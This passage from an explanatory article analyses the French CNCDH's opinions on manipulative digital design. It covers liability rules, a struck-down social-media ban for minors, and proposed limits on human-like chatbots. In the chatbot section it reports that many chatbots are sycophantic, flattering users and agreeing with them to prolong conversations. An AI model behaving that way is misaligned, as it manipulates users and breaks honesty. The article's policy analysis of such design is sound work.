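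The commission also warned that the ban on social networks for under-15s, then before Parliament, should not distract from design, which affects everyone. Journal du Net's *Le Conseil constitutionnel censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council struck down the general ban as disproportionate in August 2026, and that President Macron asked for a new, legally sound bill. The ruling removed the main alternative to the design approach for now, but did not endorse that approach.

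### Who pays for harmful design?

If a teenager becomes depressed after months on a social network, her family can already sue in France, but they have to prove that the design of the service caused her illness, and depression usually has several possible causes. New EU rules on defective products cover software and psychological harm without requiring proof of fault. But they exclude discrimination and breaches of privacy, and the European Commission has abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI.

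The CNCDH would link compensation to its two lists. A company that used a blacklisted practice would be automatically liable to the people it harmed. A victim of a grey-listed practice would present some initial evidence, and the company would then have to show that its system was lawful and respected users' autonomy. French courts already divide the burden of proof in a similar way when an employee alleges discrimination.

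The first of these rules is unclear on the most important point, whether the family must still prove that the practice caused the damage. The body of the opinion refers to damage *resulting* from the practice, which suggests they must. The recommendation itself makes the company liable as soon as a victim *alleges* damage. Since nearly every large video service uses autoplay, the second version could make platforms liable for many illnesses they didn't cause.

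The commission takes encouragement from the United States, where a Californian court in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about designs that were addictive for minors. The case shows claims about design can succeed in court, but American liability law differs enough from French law that the ruling is little guide to what a French judge would decide.

### Human-like AI

In its 2026 opinion, the CNCDH extends its 2022 concern about describing machines in human terms to the products themselves. Developers give chatbots first names, have them write "I", slow down their replies as if they were thinking, or add hesitation to their voices. AI companions also adapt to each user's personality. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter people and agree with whatever they say, which keeps the conversation going.

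The commission wants to ban sycophantic design, along with features that by their nature encourage people to treat a machine as human. Other chatbots would have to remind users regularly that they are talking to an AI. Providers would need safeguards against harmful exchanges, and independent auditors would test those safeguards. People could refuse or uninstall a chatbot built into a social network, as Zolynski and her colleagues had proposed in the Anses study.

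The ban on sycophancy is reasonably clear, though regulators would need a way to tell flattery from ordinary politeness. The ban on human-like features is much vaguer. Almost every chatbot writes in the first person, and the opinion leaves open whether that alone would break the ban. In 2022 the CNCDH mentioned companion robots for elderly people as a possible legitimate use of emotion recognition, but it hasn't explained how the stricter approach would apply to them.

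### Was she the rapporteur?

Neither the 2022 opinion nor its press release names a rapporteur, and there is no evidence that Zolynski led the drafting. Her membership of the commission does not by itself make her the opinion's author.

She is much more closely connected with the 2026 opinion. It cites her book and the Anses study, and in an annex the CNCDH thanks that year's students on the master's degree she runs for helping to organise and transcribe the hearings. The CNCDH also thanks Margaux Debosque-Trubert, a doctoral student at Paris 1 and one of Zolynski's co-authors on the study, for helping to prepare the opinion.

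All this would fit with Zolynski having led the work, but the annex doesn't list her in that role, and the outright bans differ from her earlier published position. Her research clearly informed the opinion, though the recommendations are the commission's.
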